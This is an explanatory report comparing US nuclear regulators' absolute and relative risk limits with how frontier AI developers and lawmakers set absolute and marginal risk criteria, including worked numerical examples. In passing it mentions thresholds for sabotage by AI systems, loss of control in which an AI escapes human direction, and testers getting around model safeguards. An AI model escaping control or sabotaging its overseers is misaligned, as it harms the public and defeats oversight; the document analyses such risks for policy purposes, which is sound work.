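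In March 2011 the commissioners decided to keep the existing guidance for the time being. They said new reactors should have more operational flexibility than old ones and told the staff to test the guidance on realistic cases.

### SECY-12-0081 and the case for relative limits

The staff ran workshops with the industry and other interested parties from May to October 2011. They worked through possible licence changes and applied real inspection findings from existing plants to the new designs. NRC's *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors* (2012), or SECY-12-0081, reported the results. The staff found no potentially significant loss of safety from licence changes under Regulatory Guide 1.174 and related programmes, partly because requirements such as defense in depth and monitoring would limit what owners could do.

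They did find a gap outside the guide. Owners can change some details of a certified design without NRC approval, and in the worst case could permanently remove certain equipment for severe accidents, such as igniters that burn off hydrogen. The charts would not apply to such a removal, since they are used only for requests that reach the NRC.

Inspection findings were a harder problem, because a new reactor would probably get a finding worse than green only if one cause disabled several systems or important equipment stayed out of service for a long time. The staff proposed adding "deterministic backstops", engineering triggers that would prompt a response whatever the calculated risk, such as a limit on how long equipment could be out of service.

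In April 2012 the advisory committee recommended that the NRC consider judging significance by the proportional change in risk, for inspection findings and in other risk-informed decisions. It also recommended that the NRC clarify the use of such relative measures in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The staff declined, arguing that this would in effect lower the limits for new reactors, a change the commissioners had not approved. The committee discussed the disagreement again in its July 2012 letter, *SECY-12-0081*.

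A simple relative rule, such as barring any change that would raise a plant's CDF by more than 10 percent, shows both the appeal of the idea and its main weakness.

| Base CDF | Largest increase under the guide | Largest increase under a 10 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁶ |

The relative rule would preserve the safety of the new plant, but it would let the riskiest plant in the table add 500 times as much risk as the safest. For people living nearby, an extra 10⁻⁶ is the same danger whichever plant it comes from, so a fixed amount limits harm better. A proportional rise is more useful as a warning. If a plant's CDF jumps tenfold, it may have lost most of a layer of protection, even if the total remains tiny. The committee's own proposal was less crude than a flat percentage. Apostolakis thought it would still give low-risk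 reactors more flexibility, and that a different curve might strike a better balance.

In his 2012 vote, Apostolakis called for serious study of relative measures but did not endorse the committee's version. He objected that a deterministic backstop was another kind of new threshold that lacked a sufficient technical basis. Allison Macfarlane, the new chairman, and Magwood shared his doubts, although Magwood still favoured absolute limits. Svinicki approved the staff's plan.

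On 22 October 2012, the commissioners rejected the backstops and told the staff to re-examine relative measures for inspection findings, or explain why such measures would not work. They did not change the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The staff replied with NRC's *Recommendations for Risk-Informing the Reactor Oversight Process for New Reactors*, which proposed supplementing risk estimates with qualitative measures. The commissioners rejected that proposal in June 2014 and asked for a structured qualitative assessment only for events or conditions that the plant's risk models do not cover. The 2018 revision of the guide kept the fixed increments, so the tenfold increase at the plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁷ is still in Region III.

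### Different measures before and after fuel loading

SECY-12-0081 also settled which measures apply to a new light-water reactor at each stage. While reviewing a design, the NRC uses two measures that are not on the guide's charts. Large release frequency (LRF) is the frequency of all large releases, whether early or late. Conditional containment failure probability (CCFP) is the chance that the containment fails if core damage occurs.

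| Stage | Core damage | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | CDF below 10⁻⁴ | LRF below 10⁻⁶ and CCFP below 0.1 |
| Operation | CDF, with the guide's limits | LERF, with the guide's limits |

The LRF goal is the old guideline for "large releases", a term the staff had failed to define. It stayed in use in design reviews, where each reactor manufacturer supplied its own definition. The Nuclear Energy Institute said that all of these definitions included releases much smaller than "large", which makes the goal harder to meet and designs difficult to compare.

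The three design goals do not quite fit together. If every containment failure causes a large release, then:

LRF = CDF × CCFP

A design with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ and a CCFP of 0.1 would have an LRF of 10⁻⁵, ten times the goal. Dube thought a CCFP much below 0.1 would be hard to achieve for most new designs, so the CDF has to be below about 10⁻⁵ to meet the LRF goal. In 1990 the commissioners refused to adopt 10⁻⁵ as the CDF goal for new reactors, but the LRF goal and the practical limit on CCFP together have nearly the same effect.

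For operation, the staff considered keeping LRF and CCFP, keeping them alongside LERF, or switching to LERF at or before the first loading of fuel. They recommended the switch because the operating rules already used LERF and LRF had no agreed definition. The commissioners approved it, and the NRC stops using LRF and CCFP for a plant after the switch.

The switch leaves late releases without a numerical limit. Suppose a plant has a CDF of 10⁻⁶ and a CCFP of 0.1, and a change would make the containment fail in 90 percent of core damage accidents, but only after everyone nearby has left. CCFP would rise to nine times its goal, but ΔLERF would be zero, so the change would pass the guide's second chart. The NRC could still refuse it on defense-in-depth grounds. The staff planned to strengthen that protection by citing in the guide an existing objective that the containment hold for about 24 hours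 after core damage in the more likely severe accidents.

### Reactors without core damage in the usual sense

CDF suits a reactor with solid fuel under water, where losing the water leads to overheating. In some molten-salt reactors, the fuel is already dissolved in a hot liquid, so "core damage" does not describe an accident. Dube excluded such designs in 2009, remarking that CDF might no longer be useful for them. The NRC's current Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers only light-water reactors. In 2024 slides, the Electric Power Research Institute was still asking what could replace CDF and LERF where they do not fit.

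One answer is a comprehensive risk metric, which measures a plant's overall risk instead of the frequency of one kind of accident, so a regulator can apply it to any technology. An example is the yearly risk of fatal cancer for an average person within 10 miles. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the frequency of each possible release by the chance that the release gives such a person a fatal cancer, then adds the results. The figures below are for a hypothetical molten-salt reactor.

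| Release | Frequency per year | Chance of fatal cancer per person | Yearly risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of radioactive gas | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Fuel spill, building intact | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Fuel spill, building breached | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |

The total is 3×10⁻⁹, far below the allowance of 1.9×10⁻⁶ in the NRC's health objectives. A regulator could apply the guide's two-part test to this measure. For CDF, the boundaries for added risk are 1 percent and 10 percent of the limit on total CDF. The same percentages of the cancer allowance would be 1.9×10⁻⁸ and 1.9×10⁻⁷. However, the problem of proportion would return, because an increase of 1.8×10⁻⁸ would fall in the lowest band but make this reactor seven times as risky.

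This approach also needs a Level 3 PRA and loses the separate emphasis on preventing accidents that the CDF limit provides. The invented reactor leaks gas once a century on average, but these leaks add very little to the total.

Another possibility is a frequency-consequence curve, which sets a lower permitted frequency for accidents with worse consequences. Such a curve applies to each accident separately, so it does not by itself limit their combined risk. A regulator that used it in place of CDF would still need a measure of total risk.

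### Part 53

Part 53 of the NRC's regulations is a voluntary licensing framework for reactors of any type. The commissioners approved part of the staff's draft in March 2024, after declining to make the health objectives mandatory. The proposed version that White examined later that year required applicants to use a comprehensive risk metric, which White called a departure from the NRC's earlier use of such measures. Part 53 has since become part of the regulations, and the final rule may differ from the proposal White examined. The NRC proposed amendments to Part 53 in July 2026.

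The US Nuclear Industry Council, a trade group, supported leaving the health objectives out of the rule but thought applicants should be free to use them. Its 2024 slides noted that the objectives apply to any reactor and allow comparisons between technologies, and that anyone using another measure would have to settle again how safe is safe enough. That is a good argument for a common measure, because if every applicant proposes its own, the NRC cannot place two plants on the same chart, and an applicant may favour a measure that makes its design look safe.

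As a condition for a first licence, a comprehensive metric sets a criterion for total risk but does not determine how much risk a later change may add. The NRC would need a separate criterion for added risk to reproduce the test in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

### The changes of 2026

Two NRC guides from 2026 are relevant to that gap. Regulatory Guide 1.261, issued in June, covers how to evaluate changes at plants licensed largely through a PRA. DG-1443, a draft from August, covers comprehensive risk metrics. Their subjects alone do not establish that either guide pairs total risk with added risk, since the first could limit only increases and the second could define only the total.

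The July proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, treats the pairing differently in different provisions:

- **Changes without NRC approval.** The rule would keep the pairing, but its limits on added risk would still be fixed amounts. A plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁷ could add almost 5×10⁻⁷, making core damage nearly six times as frequent, and stay within them.
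- **Alternatives to existing acceptance criteria.** Licensees could propose their own risk-informed criteria in place of prescriptive ones. According to the NRC's August slides, an alternative must provide the same level of safety, a higher standard than the "no undue risk" required for an exemption. This compares the plant with and without the alternative, so it is closer to a limit on added risk than to one on the total. The slides mention several other risk-informed criteria without listing them.
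- **Which events to analyse.** The proposed rule and its draft guidance would sort the events that start accidents by frequency and set the depth of analysis accordingly. This ignores the pairing, because a threshold for each event limits neither the plant's total risk nor the amount a change adds.

The comment period for the rule closed on 31 August 2026, and the NRC estimates that it will publish the final version in December. DG-1443 is also still a draft. The NRC has prepared a draft fourth revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, numbered DG-1394, to accompany a different rule on licensing new reactors.

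## How do AI developers and regulators set absolute and marginal risk criteria?

No AI regulator compares total and added risk as the NRC does. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, set most of their own criteria in published safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025. In AI, the risk a model adds to some baseline is usually called marginal risk. At least six of the thirteen organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The frameworks seldom state how much total risk is acceptable.

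### Capability thresholds

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, has four thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards for these models include filters that block dangerous exchanges and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The other thresholds cover help with entirely new weapons, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and the automation of research. A model would cross the research threshold if, for example, it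 could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

A capability threshold doesn't limit total risk, because the likelihood and severity of harm also depend on other things. Suppose a model can give useful help with a weapon and its safeguards stop 99 percent of the people who try to get it. If the number of people who try rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the number who succeed rises from ten to 1,000, although the model and its safeguards are the same. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are.

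Each threshold also covers one kind of danger. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often have no method for adding up different risks, or leave the method implicit. A capability threshold is therefore closer to the NRC's deterministic rules, which require a safety system without calculating the remaining risk, than to a limit on core damage frequency.

### Four frameworks compared

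Companies revise these documents often. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 version. For the other three, it uses the versions Williams and colleagues quoted in October 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

| Company and version | Absolute criterion | Marginal criterion | Baseline | Clause about competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed limit, but regular reports must assess "remaining absolute risk" | Anthropic may argue that its own systems add relatively little risk | Other developers' systems; for new weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | If clearly ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until the risk is contained or it no longer has "a significant lead" |
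| OpenAI, April 2025 | No numerical limit; "High" and "Critical" capabilities require safeguards | Weaker safeguards must "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | A competitor's model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards but must announce this and stay "more protective" than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No numerical limit; critical capabilities call for safeguards | Security may change if capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models | Publicly available models with weaker security | It considers some safeguards of limited value unless the whole field adopts them |
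| Meta, February 2025 | The outcome must be catastrophic, with no limit on its likelihood | The model must "uniquely enable" the outcome | The world without "this particular model" | No separate clause, but a competitor's equally capable model can keep Meta's below the threshold |

Meta's test comes closest to considering only marginal risk. A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. If two companies released equally dangerous models, an attacker could use either, so neither would meet the definition. Williams and colleagues note that Meta does not explain how it applies the test in practice.

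OpenAI attaches the most conditions to lowering its safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that a competitor has released or developed a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. It also promises to share information showing that its own safeguards remain stronger. But if the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still keep that promise.

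Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September but kept the comparison with public models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down for letting small increases in risk over competitors justify deployment. Every company it assessed scored below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

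### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to have something closer to an absolute criterion. In the summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

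From October 2024, Anthropic included an exception to the commitment, saying it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, says the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

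In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends, for example, that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with basic chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research.

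Under the current policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must also publish:

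- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits there are in continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide. But if the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

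Anthropic's rules cover total and added risk in the same document, which most companies' rules do not. If total risk is high, Anthropic can still go ahead, but it must explain more and get approval from more people. In the NRC's middle band, by contrast, a high total is a reason to reject the request.

Anthropic's strictest commitment applies when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the research automation threshold. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it makes no firm commitment to delay when several companies are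 close in capability and at least one is careless, which may be when total risk is highest.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025).

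According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code calls for criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin. The margin should allow for uncertainties such as tests that miss some of a model's capabilities, later gains in capability, and users who get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer should add safeguards, stop the deployment or recall the model. The code doesn't set a single number for all developers, who may estimate risk as a probability distribution or as a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Ziosi and colleagues also report that companies often leave out the safety margin when they apply their thresholds.

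The code is unclear about whether a developer may use competitors as its baseline. Williams and colleagues interpret it as allowing comparisons with open models for security measures, such as protection against theft. They find it less clear whether the code allows this for other safety measures.

The AI Act requires an acceptable level of remaining risk for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, but sets no numerical limit. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

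California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the possible harm, for example more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident, but sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for these state laws and the AI Act, which may help explain why legislators have mostly required companies to have criteria but let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

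### The case for marginal criteria

A model adds no risk if it offers nothing beyond what is already available. If anyone can download a model that gives dangerous instructions, blocking the same instructions in a second model may protect nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run, adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. It recommends the most intensive checks for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models.

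Added risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody can estimate their absolute probability well, but researchers can run experiments comparing people who have an AI model with people who don't. PRA also estimates changes in risk more accurately than total risk, because many of its errors cancel out when one result is subtracted from another.

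Safeguards also take time and money. A company that keeps strict safeguards while its competitors do not may lose customers without making the world noticeably safer. Williams and colleagues call marginal risk sensible in general but object to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

### Is the added risk really small?

A company that cites a competitor to justify weaker safeguards must show that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this. In 2025 Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It would know even less about a competitor's model, and competitors may keep their safeguards confidential.

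Even with perfect information, the total stays the same only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three:

- Attackers know about the competitor's model.
- They can easily switch to it.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker might already use the better-known model and never discover that a lesser-known one would help more.

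The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a second company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own users to the same harm, so total harm rises with the number of users. Risk also adds up for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. If one model has a 1 percent chance of causing such an event, a second one like it roughly doubles the chance.

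A developer's marginal risk can also be smaller because other developers are dangerous. *marginal risk is bs*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of three developers with independent risks of 80 percent each. If these are chances of a global catastrophe, the total is 99.2 percent. Without one of the developers it would still be 96 percent, so each can claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. The example is extreme, but it shows that a small marginal figure does not establish that a company is acting safely, since all three developers could use the same argument to continue.

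### Baselines that move

Companies also disagree about what to compare a model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently specify which they used. Anthropic uses both in one policy. Its threshold for new weapons refers to the models of 2023, and its marginal argument refers to other current systems.

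The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 percent without modern AI, each new model adds 0.1 percentage points, and the limit on added risk is 0.25 points. Every release passes if it is compared with the models already available, even though the yearly chance reaches 3 percent after twenty releases. If releases are instead compared with the original 1 percent, the third fails because the total increase has reached 0.3 points. A similar thing happens at a nuclear plant when a PRA update counts earlier increases as part of base risk.

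Several writers call this the "boiling frog" problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they can use marginal analysis. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially, and rejects comparisons between a company's current and previous open-weight releases.

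A pre-AI baseline avoids the drift, but it can require a company to hold back a new model that adds no further risk. In the example, this would happen if the models already available had raised the yearly chance by 0.3 points. The baseline also becomes harder to estimate the longer modern AI has been in use. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They do not ask every developer to use a pre-AI baseline.

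### The 2024 proposal for numerical limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies and regulators state directly how much risk is too much. In its example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a model to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. This numerical limit applies to the increase in risk, not the total.

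They thought such limits would prevent companies from deciding what was acceptable after seeing the results. But they recognised that AI risk estimates were highly unreliable and that a limit might tempt companies to produce low estimates. So they recommended defining a risk limit, working out which capabilities would push risk above it, and making those the capability thresholds. Day-to-day decisions would rely on these thresholds until risk estimates improved. They considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the risk limits.

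At a summit in Seoul that year, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The agreement allowed them to define these thresholds by capabilities instead of risk estimates, and most did. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still mostly expressed acceptable risk through capability thresholds.

The proposal has had more influence on research. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends defining categories of expected harm and fixing the safeguards for each in advance. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute to expected harm.

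Other researchers have worked on how to estimate these risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides attacks, such as ransomware against small firms, into steps. It estimates the risk with no significant help from AI, then the risk if all the attackers use AI fully, and takes the difference as marginal risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws its baselines from historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Without AI there would be no system to lose control of, so all of that risk is marginal.

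## Could AI risk be judged by a rule of the same shape?

A regulator could write a rule for AI with the same shape as the NRC's but could not yet apply it in the same way. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total risk from AI, and nobody adds up the increases in risk from different companies. Researchers have proposed methods and criteria that would supply parts of such a rule. The full rule set out here is inferred from the NRC's guide, not taken from a published proposal, and its numbers are invented.

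### The parts of an AI rule

| Part | What the NRC relies on | Closest AI counterpart | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | Core damage and large early release | A catastrophe of a stated size, and an event that comes before it | Some laws define a catastrophe, but there is no agreed earlier event |
| Unit | One reactor | A model, a developer or the whole sector | No agreed unit |
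| Base risk | A PRA of the plant as built and operated | The yearly frequency of catastrophe from all AI in use | Only rough or partial estimates |
| Change | A proposed change to the licensing basis | A release or a major update | Partly, since others can modify a model after its release |
| Three regions | Fixed limits on ΔCDF and ΔLERF, with a limit on the total in the middle region | The same limits on the risk each release adds | No |
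| Cumulative account | The licensee keeps it and NRC staff monitor it | A public body that records every developer's increases | No |

Core damage is a useful measure because almost any reactor accident that could harm many people has to damage the core first. AI catastrophes have no such common step, since a biological attack, a cyberattack on a power grid and a loss of control over an AI system would each develop differently. Ziosi and colleagues also include harms to society and to people's rights, and note that such different harms may have no common scale. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a model's overall risk unacceptable.

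The NRC has two charts, and a request has to satisfy both. An AI regulator could likewise have a separate chart for each kind of catastrophe, so that it wouldn't have to add unlike harms together. It would also need a counterpart to core damage, a serious event that comes before the harm. One candidate is someone getting past a model's safeguards and obtaining complete, working instructions for a weapon.

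How much risk the rule allows depends on what the limit covers. If the regulator applied a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year to each model, 100 models at the limit could together cause about one catastrophe per century. A limit for each developer has the same problem to a lesser degree, because there are fewer developers than models. A limit for the whole sector matches the risk the public faces, but no single company can keep the sector within it.

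An estimate of base risk would have to cover every AI system in use, the people who might misuse it, and the defences of their targets. A model's design is only part of that estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, favours assessing whole systems, including the tools and interfaces connected to a model.

A rule that covered only public releases would miss later changes to open-weight models and companies' internal use of unreleased systems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm an open-weight model could later cause, because further training by others can weaken its protections. It suggests defining in advance which events should trigger a new comparison. Companies also often use their most advanced systems internally before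 releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do this.

The cumulative account of risk is the part of the rule that AI lacks most. A developer can keep a record of its own releases, but it can't see its competitors' estimates. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A limit for the AI sector would need a similar body to set it and to track the sector's cumulative risk.

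### Sixty releases a year

Suppose a regulator limits the frequency of AI catastrophes to 10⁻⁴ a year for the whole sector. It copies the NRC's bands, so it will consider a release that adds less than 10⁻⁶ a year without an estimate of the total. Ten developers each make six releases a year, and every release adds 9×10⁻⁷. After one year, the sector has added:

10 × 6 × 9×10⁻⁷ = 5.4×10⁻⁵ a year

After two years, the increase is 1.08×10⁻⁴. The sector passes its limit at the 112th release, in the 23rd month, although every release has met the rule. A nuclear plant could also pass the limit through small changes. In an earlier example this took 45 near-limit changes, which few plants are likely to make, while the AI sector would make 45 in nine months.

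The calculation assumes that the sector starts with no risk, that the risks add up and that every model stays in use. If the sector started at 4×10⁻⁵, it would pass the limit at the 67th release, in the 14th month. If developers withdrew each model after a year, no more than 60 would be in use at once, and the increase would not exceed 5.4×10⁻⁵. But a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

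The regulator could lower the allowance, but it would have to be less than 1.7×10⁻⁷ per release to leave room for ten years of releases at this rate. Or the regulator could check the total for every release, however small the increase. The NRC has proposed this for changes that licensees make without its approval. Checking every release suits AI better than the guide's exemption for very small increases, because the sector makes so many small increases.

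### When nobody knows the total

Checking the total works only if someone can estimate it. Suppose credible estimates of the sector's base risk run from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ a year, and a developer proposes a release that would add 5×10⁻⁶. This increase is in the middle band, so the total has to be below 10⁻⁴.

| Estimate of base risk | Total after the release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.5×10⁻⁵ | Considered, with the total far below the limit |
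| 10⁻³ | 1.005×10⁻³ | Not considered, with the total ten times the limit |

The disagreement is about the risk from everything else in the sector, so a better study of the release would not resolve it. The gap between the two estimates is also about 18 times the risk that the sixty releases add in a year, so a regulator comparing estimates from different years might not notice the build-up.

PRAs can also produce ranges this wide, and the NRC then compares the mean with the limit. If a regulator did the same here, the result would depend on how likely it thought the high estimate was. Giving the high estimate a 5 percent chance and the low one the rest puts the mean at about 6×10⁻⁵, which is acceptable, but raising that chance to 10 percent puts it at about 1.1×10⁻⁴, which is not. Much of the distribution for a reactor comes from records of how often pumps and valves fail, whereas the choice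 between 5 and 10 percent for an AI catastrophe would be mostly opinion.

The regulator could still decide by placing the burden of proof on the developer, as the NRC does with licensees in Region II. It would then have to reject every release in the middle band, even if the true total risk were only 10⁻⁵. That may be a sensible precaution, but the decision would not be based on a measurement of risk.

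### Could PRA methods supply the estimate?

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt. Assessors start with a list of a system's features, such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace how these could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then place the likelihood and severity of each risk in a band, for example one that spans a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card of absolute risk.

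Broad bands reflect the uncertainty about events with no history better than exact figures do, but they are too coarse for a test of added risk. In the example, a sector that began the year at 10⁻⁵ would end it at 6.4×10⁻⁵ after sixty releases, yet its report card would look the same because both figures fall in the same tenfold band. This is an inference about how the method would work in a two-part rule, which Wisakanto and colleagues did not design it for.

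Other researchers estimate differences instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treat marginal risk as the difference AI makes to a scenario. In the NRC's terms, this is closer to base risk, because it measures the effect of all AI rather than of one release.

A regulator could adapt this method to judge a single release. It would run the same scenario twice, once with the AI capabilities already available and once with those of the new model. Some errors would cancel, as they do when a licensee calculates ΔCDF. The result would still cover only the scenarios chosen for analysis.

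Jackson and colleagues doubt that nuclear methods transfer without major changes. Classical PRA assumes that engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose AI operates in settings too open for that. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. They describe the method of Wisakanto and colleagues as robust and defensible, but this is not an independent endorsement because Wisakanto is also an author of their paper.

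The paper also considers Bayesian networks, which link each event to the events that affect its probability. Analysts can update such a network when a new test result or incident report arrives, so it would suit a total risk that changes every month. But large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities for all the links. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

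### Proposals for acceptance criteria

An estimate is useful for a decision only if there is a criterion to compare it with. Koessler and colleagues propose basing capability thresholds partly on a risk limit, much as the NRC uses its health objectives to support its limits on accident frequencies. They cite American nuclear regulation as an unusual case where a risk limit helps determine safety measures this way.

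They argue that risk limits would bring companies' decisions closer to what society wants and direct safety spending more consistently. Limits might also keep companies from committing too early to particular safeguards, because a company could change its safeguards as long as the risk stayed acceptable. But they also note that AI has both harmful and beneficial uses, and that someone would have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safeguards and how to treat uncertainty. They conclude that a risk limit should inform a decision but not determine it. The NRC treats its charts much the same way, except where licensees approve their own changes.

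Koessler and colleagues also describe a British nuclear rule with a different shape. It treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ and as broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. Like the NRC's guide, it has three bands, but all of them apply to total risk. A regulator using this rule would not need to measure how much risk each release added, but would depend even more on an estimate of total risk, which is lacking for AI.

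*CENTRY* sets a risk budget for one deployed system and divides it among the system's data, hardware and models. Software would monitor the system's behavior, revise the estimated risk from each part and restrict the parts that seem too risky. The formal guarantees that risk will stay within budget hold only under stated assumptions, and the division is approximate because the parts can interact. The proposal is closer to the monitoring that the NRC expects after a change than to the NRC's charts. Because each budget covers only one system, ten systems could each stay within budget and together still exceed a limit for the sector.

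### What could transfer without precise numbers

A regulator could require that a release add little risk and that total risk be acceptable without knowing exact frequencies. It could rate both the added and the total risk in categories, such as "low" or "high", and refuse any release that failed either test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts a qualitative statement of the most risk that a company will tolerate in each domain. The important feature to copy is that a small increase in risk could not excuse a high total. Some companies' current frameworks allow a release on those grounds.

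An AI regulator could also adopt the NRC's practice of asking for stronger proof near a limit. Because estimates of AI risk are so uncertain, the regulator would have to treat many releases as close to the limit. It could then ask the developer to test its main assumptions, explain what the tests left out and introduce the model in stages. In its guidance, the NRC expects a slower introduction when an analysis is uncertain. An AI developer can do something similar by giving a few users access through its own servers before a wider release, but it can't return to an earlier stage after publishing the model's weights.

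The duty to look for reductions when the total seems high is perhaps the easiest part to copy, because it doesn't require anyone to calculate the total. Each of the NRC's three warning signs has a plausible AI counterpart:

- An analysis of one danger, such as cyberattacks, already gives a risk above the limit for all dangers.
- Testers have found a reliable way around the safeguards of a widely used model.
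- There has been a series of serious incidents.

At a nuclear plant, the licensee has to respond because the risk comes from its own reactor. The risk of the whole AI sector comes from many companies, so each could wait for the others to reduce it. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every developer that applies for a release to propose its own reduction.

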